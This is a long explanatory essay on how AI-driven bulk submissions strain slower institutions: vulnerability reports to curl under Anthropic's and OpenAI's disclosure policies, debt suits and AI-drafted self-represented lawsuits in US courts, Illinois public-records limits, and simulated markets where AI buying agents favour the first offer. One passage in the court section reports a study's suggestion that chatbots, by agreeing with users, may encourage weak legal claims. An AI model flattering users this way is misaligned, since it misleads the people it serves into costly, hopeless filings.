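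On September 15, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported curl's first high-severity flaw since 2023. Under rare conditions, a malicious server could run its own code on the computer of someone uploading a file to it. Stenberg explains in *A UAF turned RCE* that the team confirmed the flaw within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks. The fix came out on October 14, along with fixes for 23 other flaws.

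If Tong had sent that report on July 1, nobody on the team would have read it for 33 days. The closure did no known harm, but that was partly luck. A safer version would still accept reports of the most serious flaws, although someone would have to check whether each urgent report was in fact urgent. According to Stenberg, people had labeled every report critical under the bounty.

In late October, curl received about ten reports a day for several days and changed its procedure again. From October 26, it asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws on its public issue tracker and kept only high and critical ones private. According to *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026), more than 90% of reports in recent years were clearly below high severity. Each report takes as much work as before, but outsiders can now help. The change gives attackers slightly more time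 to use a minor flaw before users have the fix, which Stenberg accepts as unavoidable. In *Dear Open Source Developers* (2026), the security writer Josh Bressers urged other projects to do something similar.

curl is not a typical project. It has full-time developers and paying customers, while the median open-source project has one maintainer, according to Stenberg. But the rise in reports is not peculiar to curl. People from 27 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg in an informal poll that they had seen it too. Several projects also took a break that summer, and figures from them would help show whether curl's quiet August was typical.

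### Pacing by the sender

A closure holds back every report. Pacing can be more selective, because a sender that knows what it has found can report the worst flaws first and keep the rest until the maintainers are ready. Stenberg's guide to good reports advises anyone who has found several problems to ask the maintainers how they want to receive the others, perhaps gradually.

In September 2026, Aisle sent curl 160 ordinary bugs separately from its vulnerability reports, many with suggested fixes. The maintainers worked through them in whatever order they liked, with no deadline, according to Stenberg's newsletter of September 25. Joshua Rogers of Aisle had also become the fourth most frequent author of changes to curl that year, so the company was doing some of the repair work as well as adding to it.

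Anthropic's written policy, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, says that a human researcher has generally reviewed and confirmed each finding the company reports. Anthropic labels findings that came from AI and includes a possible fix when it has one. It also promises to try to agree on a pace the maintainers can sustain before sending a large volume of findings to one project, except for flaws that attackers are already exploiting.

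The promise leaves Anthropic considerable freedom. The policy doesn't define what counts as a large volume or cover what happens if the maintainers don't reply to the request to agree on a pace. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether Anthropic is keeping the promise, because only the company knows everything it has found.

Agreeing to receive reports also doesn't make them easy to handle. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) describes how curl joined Anthropic's scanning service in late October and on November 5 received one automated email listing 45 vulnerabilities and 23 ordinary bugs. By November 14 the team considered five of the 45 real vulnerabilities and almost all the others just bugs, according to that week's newsletter. Stenberg didn't complain, since curl had asked for the scan and other people would probably have found the same problems and reported them one by one.

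### 21 reports and three patches a day

Anthropic publishes running totals from its search for security flaws in open-source software. The table compares the May figures, reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch*, with the November figures on Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026).

| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
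| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |

Over those 164 days, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and learned of about three patches a day. The number of reported flaws not known to be patched rose from about 1,500 to almost 4,500. Maintainers had acknowledged 91% of the reports by May but only 71% by November, which may be another sign of overload.

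The count of patches is too low because Anthropic counts only the fixes it knows about, and some projects release a fix without publishing an advisory. Maintainers have also had little time to fix recently reported flaws, but that delay alone can't account for the gap. Serious flaws took an average of two weeks to fix, according to The Decoder, and at 21 reports a day, only about 300 would arrive in that time. That average may be too low, because it presumably excludes flaws that nobody has fixed yet.

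The number of reports is uncertain too. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the November total is lower than October's because the company removed duplicates and withdrawn findings. If May's total also contained duplicates, the true rate of new reports was somewhat higher than 21 a day.

These totals don't show how many projects Anthropic has overloaded. It sent the 5,087 reports to 680 projects, an average of seven or eight each in a year. A maintainer could probably cope with that if the reports were evenly spread and nobody else were reporting flaws. But in May, Anthropic said several maintainers had asked it to slow down because they needed more time to design fixes.

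Much of the restraint so far may come from a shortage of people to check findings before they are reported. Six outside security firms do this for Anthropic, which calls human review the step that limits how many findings it can report. By November the firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but Anthropic had reported only 1,862 of those to maintainers. It sent maintainers another 3,225 without this outside check, in some cases because they had asked for them. If AI could do the checking, reports could increase sharply, and the promise to pace them would matter much more.

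The firms judged 94% of the findings they reviewed to be real, while the curl project accepted only five of 45 as vulnerabilities. The two figures cover different findings and use different standards. The firms' figure includes duplicates and flaws that a project is unlikely to fix, whereas curl counted only findings it thought deserved a CVE number and an advisory. A sender can therefore be right about nearly every bug and still give maintainers a lot of work they consider unimportant.

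### Shorter deadlines from January 2027

Until the end of 2026, Anthropic gives maintainers 90 days before it publishes a flaw. For flaws it reports on or after January 1, 2027, the default falls to 30 days if they are critical or high-severity and 45 days otherwise. It publishes sooner if a patch comes out first, but generally withholds full technical details for 30 days after the patch. Maintainers who are making progress can ask for another 14 days.

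Suppose Anthropic has found 60 minor flaws in a project whose maintainers can fix two a week. If it reports them all at once, the maintainers can fix about 26 within 90 days but only about 13 within 45, so a 45-day deadline would make about 47 public without a fix. If it reports two a week, the maintainers can fix each one well before its deadline. A busy project can therefore meet the shorter deadlines only if Anthropic keeps its promise to pace its reports.

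Pacing doesn't speed up repairs. The last of the 60 flaws still waits about 30 weeks, but on Anthropic's list instead of the maintainers'. That spares the maintainers a backlog, but they can't see the whole list and choose what to fix first, so they depend on Anthropic to judge which flaws matter most. Pacing also works only if other senders do the same, because ten companies that each send two reports a week would still overwhelm this project.

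The new deadlines would have been tight even for curl. It took 29 days to release the fix for its high-severity flaw, one day under the new limit, even with a shorter release cycle. Its July closure would have been a bigger problem. If maintainers don't respond within 15 days, Anthropic aims to turn to an outside coordinator and still publish on schedule. A high-severity flaw reported on July 1 would have become public on July 31, three days before curl reopened. Anthropic can adjust deadlines in unusual circumstances, but its policy doesn't specify whether a maintainer's holiday would count.

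### OpenAI's open-ended timetable

OpenAI takes almost the opposite approach. Its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets no fixed date for publication and normally waits for the maintainers' consent. In *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025), the company explained that it expected its models to find more bugs, and more complex ones, which could take longer to fix.

| | Anthropic, from January 2027 | OpenAI |
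|---|---|---|
| Human review | A researcher has generally confirmed each finding | A security engineer reviews each report |
| Number of reports | Seeks an agreed pace before sending a large volume | No promise |
| Time before publication | 30 or 45 days by default | No fixed limit |
| Flaws under attack | Aims to publish after 7 days, with no pacing | May publish without consent |

One of OpenAI's stated principles is "high scale, low friction", and its policy does not limit how many reports it may send to a project. If it sent the 60 flaws in the earlier example at once, there would be no deadline for making them public, but the maintainers would have 30 weeks of work waiting. Stenberg wrote in May that having such a list and not controlling it takes a mental toll.

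OpenAI also keeps the right to publish if maintainers haven't shown "appropriate diligence". An overloaded volunteer can look negligent from outside, so OpenAI's lack of a deadline protects maintainers less than it appears to. An overloaded project would do best with both Anthropic's promise about pace and OpenAI's patience over minor flaws.

### When waiting is too dangerous

The case for speed is that attackers can use the same tools. Several researchers working independently often report the same flaw to curl, which suggests that an attacker could find it too. Anthropic warned in May that models as capable as its own would soon be widely available. If attackers are likely to find a flaw within weeks, keeping it secret for 90 days protects users much less than it once did.

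This is a good argument for telling maintainers early and fixing serious flaws quickly, but a weaker one for publishing before a fix exists. Publication could let some users protect themselves by turning off the affected feature, but many wouldn't know they had the software, and it would also alert attackers who hadn't yet found the flaw. A short deadline helps if it makes an inattentive company act, but a volunteer who is already working through the reports as fast as possible can't speed up to meet it.

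Anthropic is right not to pace reports of flaws that attackers are already exploiting, because secrecy has largely failed by then and every day of delay can harm someone. But this exemption covers only known attacks, and the first victims may not notice an attack for months. A flaw that would let strangers take over computers should go to the maintainers immediately, however many reports they already have, and the sender should hold back minor reports to make room for it. Anthropic says it prioritizes critical and high-severity flaws, but its policy doesn't exempt them from pacing.

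## Bulk filings in courts and records offices

Unlike the curl project, which could stop taking reports for a month, a court can't turn away new lawsuits while it catches up. It also can't add judges quickly, since only Congress can create new federal judgeships. Courts dealt with bulk filing long before chatbots because debt collection companies had automated their side of the work.

### Debt suits by the hundred thousand

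A debt buyer purchases unpaid debts from banks, hospitals and other creditors, sometimes for less than one cent on the dollar. It tries to collect the full amount, often by suing. Debt suits by buyers and original creditors rose from under 1.7 million in 1993 to about 4 million in 2013, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *How Debt Collectors Are Transforming the Business of State Courts* (2020). Their share of civil cases in US state courts grew from one in nine to one in four.

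In its complaint in *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Frederick J. Hanna & Associates, P.C.* (2014), the federal regulator alleged that the law firm, with 8 to 16 lawyers and hundreds of other staff, filed more than 350,000 suits in Georgia in five years. According to the complaint, support staff and an automated system worked out whom to sue, and the staff drafted the papers. One lawyer signed about 138,000 suits in two years, or 1,300 a week, and the firm expected its lawyers to spend no more than a minute on each.

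To win in court, a debt buyer usually submits an affidavit, a sworn statement from someone who claims to know that the debt is genuine. Many buyers had no original contracts or bills, so employees signed affidavits without checking anything, a practice known as robo-signing. In *Debt Buyers, Part I*, Lori Swanson, Minnesota's former attorney general, reports that employees of Midland, one of the largest buyers, admitted signing up to 400 affidavits a day without reading them.

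These methods worked because most defendants never replied. In Oregon, only 4% of people sued for debt responded, and almost seven in ten cases from 2017 to 2023 ended in a default judgment, according to Petersburg Pilot's *The number of debt collection cases in Alaska state courts is soaring* (2025). A court grants the plaintiff a default judgment when the defendant hasn't answered, without considering the facts. Defendants may not recognize the company suing them. In many states they must also file a formal written answer by a tight deadline, and some must pay hundreds of dollars to file it, according to The Journalist's Resource.

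According to the complaint, the Georgia firm routinely dropped suits when people responded to them, more than 40,000 in all. Some of those debts may have been genuine, since proving a small debt can cost more than the debt is worth. But the pattern suggests that the firm relied on not having to prove its claims. The allegations never went to trial because the CFPB and the firm proposed a settlement.

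A civil court mostly relies on each side to point out what is wrong with the other's case. For instance, a debt may be too old to sue over, but the court usually considers this only if the defendant raises it. Checking the bulk filers' claims was therefore left to the defendants, who lacked the capacity to do it, and the courts kept issuing judgments quickly.

When lawsuits cost less, debt buyers can also sue over smaller debts. Suppose a suit costs $250 to prepare and file, and the buyer wins 70% of its cases and collects half of what it wins. It recovers 35% of the debt on average, so suing pays only if the debt is more than about $714. If software cuts the cost to $175, the threshold falls to $500. In The New York Times' *It’s Easier Than Ever for Debt Collectors to Take Consumers to Court* (2026), the Stanford law professor David Freeman Engstrom says that technology lets buyers profit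 from smaller balances.

Debt suits have been rising again. In four states with data, the debt buyer LVNV Funding filed nearly five times as many suits in 2025 as in 2019 and accounted for 23% of the total, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Debt Collection Lawsuits Continue to Flood State and Local Courts* (2026). Household debt has also reached a record, so nobody knows how much of the rise is due to AI.

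### More people suing without a lawyer

Chatbots give individuals some of the same ability to produce legal documents cheaply. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, looked for the effect in US federal courts. They used records of more than 4.5 million civil cases from fiscal year 2005 onwards, excluding prisoners' cases and organized mass litigation. They matched these with 46 million entries from court dockets, which list everything that happens in a case, including motions, replies and orders.

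For almost two decades, about 11% of cases involved someone without a lawyer. The share was still 11.4% in fiscal 2023, which began shortly before ChatGPT's release, but it rose to 14.5% in 2024 and 16.8% in 2025. The number of these cases reached 41,490, up from an average of 23,210 a year before 2023. Cases in which both sides had lawyers did not decline. A second database in the same study shows a similar increase, from about 14% to 19.9%.

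The increase came from plaintiffs, who choose to go to court, not from defendants. It was concentrated in types of case that people had often brought without a lawyer before, such as civil rights and employment discrimination. The share hardly changed in more specialized fields, such as patents and product liability.

Each case also generated more docket entries. By the second quarter of 2025, in the 54 of 94 district courts with complete records, cases involving self-represented people produced 158% more entries per court in their first 180 days than before AI. Entries per case rose by 38%, from 16.9 to 23.3, which implies that the number of cases per court grew by about 87%. Cases with lawyers also had 23% more entries each, perhaps because lawyers use AI too.

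A count of entries is only a rough measure of work, because a one-line scheduling order and a brief of several hundred pages each count once. The courts were also still finishing self-represented cases at about the usual speed, with about the same share ending within 180 days as before the pandemic.

### How the cases turned out

Shah and Levy found little change in outcomes among cases that ended within 180 days. Judges dismissed about 63% of them, up from 60% before AI, and settlements rose from about 20% to 23%. Self-represented people still won fewer than 1% outright. If AI had mainly attracted hopeless cases, dismissals should have risen more.

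*The New Pro Se*, the study of federal filings mentioned earlier, is less favorable. It examined 12,842 complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit, for three features common in AI-written text: sentences of similar length, certain favorite words, and a varied vocabulary. The share of freely written complaints with strong signs of AI was 13.9 percentage points higher after ChatGPT's release than before it.

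These AI-flagged complaints cited more law, but judges dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of the others, and a larger share ended before the defendant answered. The study found no clear difference in how often plaintiffs won, but only 47 of the flagged cases had a clear judgment, and plaintiffs won three of those. *The New Pro Se* suggests that chatbots produce convincing legal prose more easily than they find the facts a claim needs, and that by agreeing with users they may encourage them to pursue weak claims.

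The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because one compares all self-represented cases before and after AI, while the other compares flagged and unflagged complaints in the same period. Both rely on cases that have already ended, so slower recent cases could turn out differently.

### How much of the rise is due to AI

To find out whether people were using AI, Shah and Levy ran 200 complaints from each year from 2019 to 2026 through Pangram, a commercial detector. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023, then 1% in 2023, 3.5% in 2024, 10.5% in 2025 and 18% in early 2026. With only 200 complaints a year, the 2026 share could plausibly be anywhere from about 13% to 24% because of random error alone. The sample also includes complaints by lawyers, so the figure doesn't measure the share of self-represented people who use AI.

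Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* calls such detectors a suspect method. They can mistake the writing of non-native English speakers for AI, and they miss much paraphrased AI text. The risk of false positives seems small here, since Pangram flagged almost none of the older complaints. But self-represented people wrote relatively few of the documents in the archive that supplied the sample, so the test is weaker evidence about their writing. Missed AI text would make the true share higher than 18%.

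AI text in a complaint doesn't show whether its author would have filed without AI. Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts said in Law360's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* that nobody has been able to answer that question.

Georgetown Law offers two other explanations. The first is economic hardship. People who fall behind on debts get sued and can't afford lawyers. But that would mainly add defendants, and the number of self-represented defendants in federal court fell slightly. Hardship could still lead some people to sue, for example over a foreclosure.

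The second explanation is that the federal government cut back its enforcement of consumer and civil rights law in 2025, leaving people to sue for themselves. This could explain part of the 2025 increase, the largest. But self-represented cases had already reached 31,478 in the fiscal year that ended in September 2024, four months before the change of administration. AI is probably an important cause of the overall rise, although its exact share is unknown.

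The most direct evidence comes from Vermont, where self-represented cases rose from about 45 a year to 1,121 in fiscal 2024. Nearly all were filed by immigrants asking the court to make the government decide their long-delayed applications. A guide on Reddit advised them to have Microsoft's Copilot draft the complaint and pay a freelance lawyer $150 to check it. Online groups recommended Vermont because its court was small and fast, but the immigration agency's backlog then spread to that court.

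As in Vermont, most people behind these AI-assisted filings are using chatbots to draft documents, not autonomous agents to decide whether to sue. Each plaintiff needs a grievance of their own and usually reads, signs and files the papers. The rise therefore shows that easier drafting can increase filings even while people make the decisions. Agents that also searched for possible claims might increase them further.

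### Fees and fines

Filing a federal lawsuit costs $405, about twice the typical fee in state courts. People can ask for a waiver if they declare under penalty of perjury that they can't afford the fee. The share of self-represented plaintiffs with a waiver fell from 42.3% to 35.9% after ChatGPT's release, according to *The New Pro Se*. The number of cases with waivers still rose by about 30% because these plaintiffs filed more cases overall, but roughly three quarters of the additional cases came from people who paid the fee.

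A higher fee would therefore discourage some of the new plaintiffs, starting with those who earn slightly too much for a waiver. It would do less to reduce heavy filing within a case, because a plaintiff pays once and can then submit any number of motions. It would also have little effect on debt buyers, since courts routinely add the fee to what a losing defendant owes.

Courts impose fines after the damage has occurred. *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* (Strom, 2026) reports that at least 24 self-represented people in the US have had to pay money for misusing AI in court since mid-2023. In the largest case, the plaintiff had filed duplicate motions and repeatedly cited cases that did not exist. His opponents asked for more than $210,000 in legal costs and got about $66,000. He appealed with a 456-page brief, most of it motions he had already filed.

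Fines also do little to deter people who can't pay, and a court must first spend time establishing what they did wrong. Fines are better suited to false citations, which are easy to check. AR Daily Digest (2026) reported in July that an Arizona appeals court had allowed penalties for invented citations even without intent to deceive.

Opponents bear much of the cost of heavy filing. A defense lawyer told Strom that employment cases brought by people without lawyers cost 10% to 15% more to defend than typical ones. Another said some AI-assisted plaintiffs replied to her filings within an hour. Lawyers usually pursue only the motions worth the expense, but a plaintiff with a chatbot can contest everything at almost no cost.

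### Permission to file, and what judges tried in 2026

Courts can also issue a pre-filing order, which requires someone with a history of baseless lawsuits to get a judge's permission before starting another. California courts can impose one on a "vexatious litigant", a category that includes anyone who has lost at least five suits in seven years while representing themselves. Under such an order, a judge reads a proposed complaint before the defendant has to respond to it.

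A pre-filing order doesn't affect anyone else's access to court. But it can't do much about thousands of people who each file one weak case, because it depends on a person's record. California's five-loss test also leaves out debt buyers, however many cases they lose, because they use lawyers.

The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork* describes a case before Judge Patrick Schiltz of Minnesota in 2026. After a divorce, Donald Sauve, aged 69, sued his ex-wife, her lawyer and a state judge. Schiltz dismissed Sauve's handwritten complaint within a month because the court lacked jurisdiction. Three months later, Sauve returned with a typed complaint prepared using ChatGPT and Claude, along with 50 further filings. The court had to read and record each one before Schiltz dismissed the case again.

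The judge then ruled that the court would shred anything else Sauve sent in, without notifying him again. The order saves the court all further work on Sauve's papers, but nobody would notice if one raised a valid point. A pre-filing order is safer because somebody still looks at each request, although that takes time.

Judges can also strike excess documents. In an Ohio lawyer's example, reported by Law360, a woman without a lawyer filed five or six very long versions of her complaint, probably with AI's help. The court struck most of them and then dismissed the case. The Ohio lawyer, whose firm represented the other side, thought her claim was good enough to win something if she had had a lawyer.

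### Caps in small-claims courts

Small-claims courts are meant to let people settle minor disputes quickly without a lawyer, but in Massachusetts debt buyers use them heavily. Three of these companies filed more than half of the state's consumer debt cases in 2025, according to GBH's *Consumer debt collection cases spike 60% in two years in Mass. courts* (2026).

In California, nobody except some public bodies may file more than two small-claims cases for over $2,500 in a calendar year, counting every court in the state. Smaller claims have no annual cap. Plaintiffs declare under penalty of perjury that they are within the limit, so clerks don't have to investigate each one. California also bars debt buyers from small-claims court, because they sue on claims they acquired from someone else.

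These rules keep the small-claims courts available for individuals, but debt buyers can still file in bulk in California's ordinary civil courts, where the two-claim cap doesn't apply. Debt collectors filed more than 182,000 claims in two California counties in 2025, nearly 30% more than the year before, according to Legal Newsline.

### Proof before judgment

Another approach is to make bulk filers prove more when they file. In 2015 the CFPB ordered the two largest debt buyers, Encore and Portfolio Recovery Associates, to pay $18 million in penalties and refund up to $61 million. It also barred them from suing without documents showing that a debt was accurate and enforceable. Virginia and Washington introduced similar requirements for debt suits in 2026, and their courts must check the documents.

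A proof requirement catches weak claims even when the defendant doesn't answer, but only if somebody reads the proof. Pew Charitable Trusts reports that courts in California, Connecticut and Minnesota, which already had such rules, may not have been examining the documents thoroughly. A court that received a mass of claims produced by software would need people to check them.

AI could help check filings. Los Angeles Superior Court is working with Stanford University on a system to help staff review debt claims. In early tests, people using it made 53% fewer errors and took 33% less time. At that rate, a clerk who checks 30 files a day without it could check about 45.

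### Illinois's slow lane for public records

Illinois's freedom of information law is gentler on heavy users. Anyone can request a public body's records and normally gets a response within five business days. A "recurrent requester" can still ask for as much as before, but the public body has 21 business days (about a month) to respond.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Administrative Code* gives three thresholds, and meeting any one is enough. They apply to requests sent to the same public body in the 12 months before the new request.

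| Requests | Period | Average rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 12 months | About one a week |
| 15 | 30 days | One every two days |
| 7 | 7 days | One a day |

Requests from news media and from nonprofit, scientific and academic organizations don't count towards these totals. The public body must tell a recurrent requester within five business days that the longer deadline applies, according to Justia's *Illinois Administrative Code*. Within the 21 days, it must provide the records, refuse for a legal reason, estimate the time and cost, or invite the requester to narrow a request that is too burdensome. If it gives an estimate, the records can take longer to arrive.

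The rule covers short bursts as well as steady use, unlike the options exchanges' monthly average of orders. A parent who sends a school district seven requests in one week during a dispute over a closure could face the slower deadline on every new request for a year. Edgar County Watchdogs reports that one township misapplied the label by counting an extra 12 days to reach the threshold, until the state's attorney general rejected its method.

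Counting requests does not measure how much work each one causes, because a heavy user can combine several into one. Hinshaw's *Informing Illinois Newsletter* (2015) explains that Illinois therefore has a separate category for "voluminous" requests, such as those that need more than 500 pages of records. The thresholds also apply to each public body separately, so an agent could send 49 requests a year to each of 1,000 towns, suitably spaced, without triggering slower handling in any of them.

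Under a 2025 amendment, a public body that reasonably believes a request didn't come from a person may ask the requester to confirm, orally or in writing, that they are one. The deadline stops running until they do. People can still use AI to write requests, since they can confirm that they are behind them. The rule may reduce requests from unattended programs, although a chatbot can write a false confirmation.

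Illinois legislators have proposed stricter limits. *SB2170* (2025), as introduced, would have lowered the thresholds and extended the deadline to 30 days. *HB4681*, from the 2025–26 session, proposed new categories of "mass" and "vexatious" requesters.

### Whom a limit would keep out

A restriction on filing may keep people who cannot afford a lawyer out of court. Nan Zhong, a software manager, contacted about 80 lawyers and organizations about suing four universities for racial discrimination after they rejected his son's applications. None took the case, so he and his son used AI to write the complaints. They have since partly defeated a motion to dismiss one of the suits, according to Law360.

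Most people's disputes are smaller than Zhong's. In *Lawyers' Monopoly and the Promises of AI*, the federal judge Bibas (2025) writes that the US legal system works for disputes worth about $50,000 or more, which are large enough to attract lawyers. Someone with a $3,000 claim may have to either use a chatbot or give up.

Self-represented plaintiffs rarely win, but dismissal rates are a poor reason to exclude them. In Shah and Levy's data, settlements within 180 days rose from about 390 a quarter to more than 900. Some defendants may have paid only because fighting would have cost more, but others presumably faced good claims. Even if a claimant's chance of success stays the same, more people get something when more can file.

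A limit's effect on access depends on what it counts. The table compares the effect on a person with one sound claim and on a company with 10,000.

| Limit | One person, one sound claim | A company with 10,000 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on AI drafting | May be unable to sue | Can use its staff and ordinary software |
| Higher filing fee | May be unable to sue without a waiver | Recovers the fee when it wins |
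| Cap of two claims a year | No effect | Blocks nearly all its claims in that court |
| Longer wait for heavy filers | No effect | Delays its claims |
| Proof with every claim | Must find the documents | Must find documents for all 10,000 |
| Pre-filing order after repeated baseless suits | No effect | Usually no effect, because it has lawyers |

A ban on AI drafting does the most harm to access and affects the largest filers least. In March 2026, New York legislators were considering a similar bill, which would stop AI tools from giving legal advice. Restricting a particular person is much easier to defend if a judge has found that they repeatedly abused the courts.

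Limits on volume protect access best, and they suit debt collection because a few companies file many of the cases. Debt Collection Lab's *How State Policies Affect Court Judgments in Debt Collection Lawsuits* found that less than 1% of plaintiffs filed over half the lawsuits in three of the four places it studied. A volume limit there could address half the load while leaving more than 99% of plaintiffs unaffected.

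A cap can block genuine claims, however. A company owed 10,000 debts could fairly object to recovering only two a year. A slow lane like Illinois's would be fairer. The court could record the date of every claim, so that none expired while waiting, and process a limited number from each company every month. It would have to count related companies together. Encore, for example, had at least three subsidiaries, each of which could otherwise get its own allowance.

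Limiting how many cases each person can file would do little about the rise in federal court filings, because most of the new plaintiffs seem to file only once. In *The New Pro Se*, 79.4% of AI-flagged complaints came from people with no earlier case in the sample, so blocking every repeat filer would have removed only about a fifth of these complaints. Courts would still have to judge the rest on their merits, and they don't have enough time to do that.

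*The New Pro Se* recommends that courts adapt through staff training and better ways to sort cases instead of restricting litigants. Shah and Levy suggest sending simple cases to magistrate judges, who have less authority than ordinary federal judges, or letting judges use AI more freely. Interim guidance for the federal courts bars judges from using AI to draft opinions, although litigants can use it to draft their filings.

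## Experiments with AI agents and slower traders in one market

Researchers can rerun a simulated market with one rule changed, or with the same rules and a different AI model, whereas courts and exchanges can rarely try two rules on the same cases. Three recent experiments of this kind are relevant to fast agents and slower participants. All the traders in these experiments, including the slow ones, were programs.

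### A market with agents on both sides

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation, built mainly at Microsoft, in which AI agents buy from other AI agents. Each customer agent acts for an invented customer who wants, for example, a plate of flautas at a restaurant with live music. Each business agent acts for an invented restaurant or building contractor and has information on its prices and amenities. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses.

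A customer agent searches a directory and messages some of the businesses it finds. A business agent can answer questions or send an offer that lists items and prices. The customer agent collects its messages and pays for one of the offers.

The experiment scored each purchase by the customer's utility:

utility = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the purchase includes every item and amenity the customer wanted, and 0 otherwise. The value is twice the average price of the items. If the items cost $12 on average, a suitable meal for $10 gives a utility of $14, while an $8 meal at a restaurant without the live music the customer wanted gives −$8. Consumer welfare is the total utility over all purchases.

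The models included GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and several smaller open models. The best models came close to the highest possible welfare when they started with the three most suitable businesses. They did worse when they had to search. Showing 100 results instead of three reduced welfare by 4% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting, and 65% for Sonnet 4.

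### Taking the first offer

Bansal and colleagues suspected that part of this loss came from agents accepting early offers. They first put three identical businesses in different orders in the search results, and the stronger models chose each position about equally often. The order in which offers arrived mattered far more. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace*, a summary for general readers, gives these shares:

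| Buying model | Chose first offer | Chose second | Chose third |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3 4B | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.3% | 0% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 80% | 13.3% | 6.7% |

GPT-4.1 was the least hasty. When hiring contractors, it took the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%.

Bansal and colleagues call this first-proposal bias and describe it as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for response speed over quality. The test doesn't fully support that description, because the ratio compares how often agents chose the first and third offers and doesn't measure how much worse a fast offer could be and still win. The ratio also seems to rest on only about 15 purchases per model, since all the shares are multiples of one fifteenth. Gemini's ratio of 13 to 1 would have been 12 to 2 if one purchase had gone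 to the third offer instead of the first. The direction of the effect is much more certain than its size, because every model that could reliably complete a purchase showed it.

### Why speed pays without a rule that rewards it

Magentic's rules do not favor early offers the way price-time priority does on a stock exchange, since a customer agent may collect several offers before it pays. But the agents' habit of favoring early offers still creates a race.

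Suppose three restaurants charge the same prices, earn $2 per order and serve 1,000 customers whose agents behave like Sonnet 4.5. The restaurant that always replies first gets 933 orders and the one that always replies last gets 67, so moving from last to first would earn a restaurant $1,732 more. All three therefore have a reason to invest in speed. A restaurant whose owner answers messages by hand would lose nearly every order to rivals that reply in seconds, even if it charged less.

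Unlike in sniping, the hasty buyer in this race also loses. If offers are spread evenly between $15 and $25, the first one averages $20 and the cheapest of three averages $17.50. Waiting for slower sellers usually also benefits the customer, unless the customer is in a hurry.

The marketplace could also hold all offers until a set time and deliver them together. The stronger models treated search results even-handedly, which suggests that this might help, but Bansal and colleagues didn't test it.

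### Do newer models still do this?

The models in the Magentic experiment are now several generations old, and no one appears to have repeated the timing test with current models. Related experiments have had mixed results.

*PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) had 28 models choose between hotels shown side by side, with every choice presented in both orders. Five small or weak models picked the first-listed hotel at least 88% of the time, whatever it offered. The other 23, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, responded to what the hotels offered, although one still chose the first about 81% of the time. This supports the idea that capable models can compare options that arrive together. However, *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) found a strong bias towards earlier options among AI shopping agents.

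Agents that have to look for options may stop too early. *CAVEAT* (2026) reviewed 200 purchase attempts and found that failures often came after the agent compared only a few visible products. In one *MemoryArena* (2026) example, GPT-5-mini bought the first suitable moisturizer for $19.99, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash kept looking and found one for $13.45. Yet Sonnet 4.5 had taken the first offer in 93% of Magentic purchases, so a model that browses patiently may still not wait for messages.

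Training can probably change how an agent chooses among buyers. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) describes a selling agent that settled on the buyer with the highest opening bid, $10.50, and never spoke to another buyer who could have paid $40.11. After training, the agent quoted its full price of $34.99 to all three buyers before choosing one.

### Batch clearing with slow traders

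A market can instead use batching to make the order of arrival matter less. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Market Is the Reward*, tested this in a simulated prediction market where each contract paid out if a particular dataset came out within 12 days. Participants traded with an automated market maker, and news about the releases arrived on random days.

Of the 30 participants, 20 used agents that followed the news. The other ten, the slow traders, had only private hints about some of the contracts and traded in 30% of the time steps. Under the continuous rule, agents acted before slow traders within each step. Under the batch rule, all orders in a step traded at one price.

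Suppose a contract trades at 40 cents, and both the news and a slow trader's hint suggest that it is worth 70. Under continuous trading, the agents buy first and push the price to 65 cents, so the slow trader pays about 67 and expects to gain 3 cents. If everyone instead trades at 55 cents, the slow trader expects to gain 15.

Across 40 simulated worlds, batching raised the slow traders' average profit from −3.4 to +9.2 in the simulation's units. Prices also moved closer to what all the available evidence justified. Without slow traders, batching made no difference. Chen and colleagues wrote down their predictions before running the simulation, so they didn't pick this result afterwards. But they also built the agents' head start into the simulation, and they acknowledge that the benefit depends on it. Batching removed that head start without giving the slow traders any news or making them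 trade more often.

### Why the protection disappeared with Claude

In a second version, Claude Haiku 4.5 and a Claude Sonnet model read news items and estimated the probability of each release day by day. A program then traded on those estimates under both rules, so the models did not choose the trading tactics.

Batching again improved the market's overall score, which rewards accurate prices and penalizes wrongly settled contracts. The score rose in all six simulated worlds, by an average of 1.09 (± 0.27). The slow traders' profit, which had risen by 12.6 in the first version, fell by 0.83 (± 0.63). With only six worlds, this small fall could be due to chance, but the large gain from the first version clearly did not recur.

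Chen and colleagues attribute this to Claude's more moderate beliefs. The agents in the first version drew strong conclusions from the news and moved prices a long way before the slow traders could act, whereas Claude moved them less. In the earlier example, if the agents raise the price only from 40 to 45 cents before the slow trader buys, batching has little to correct.

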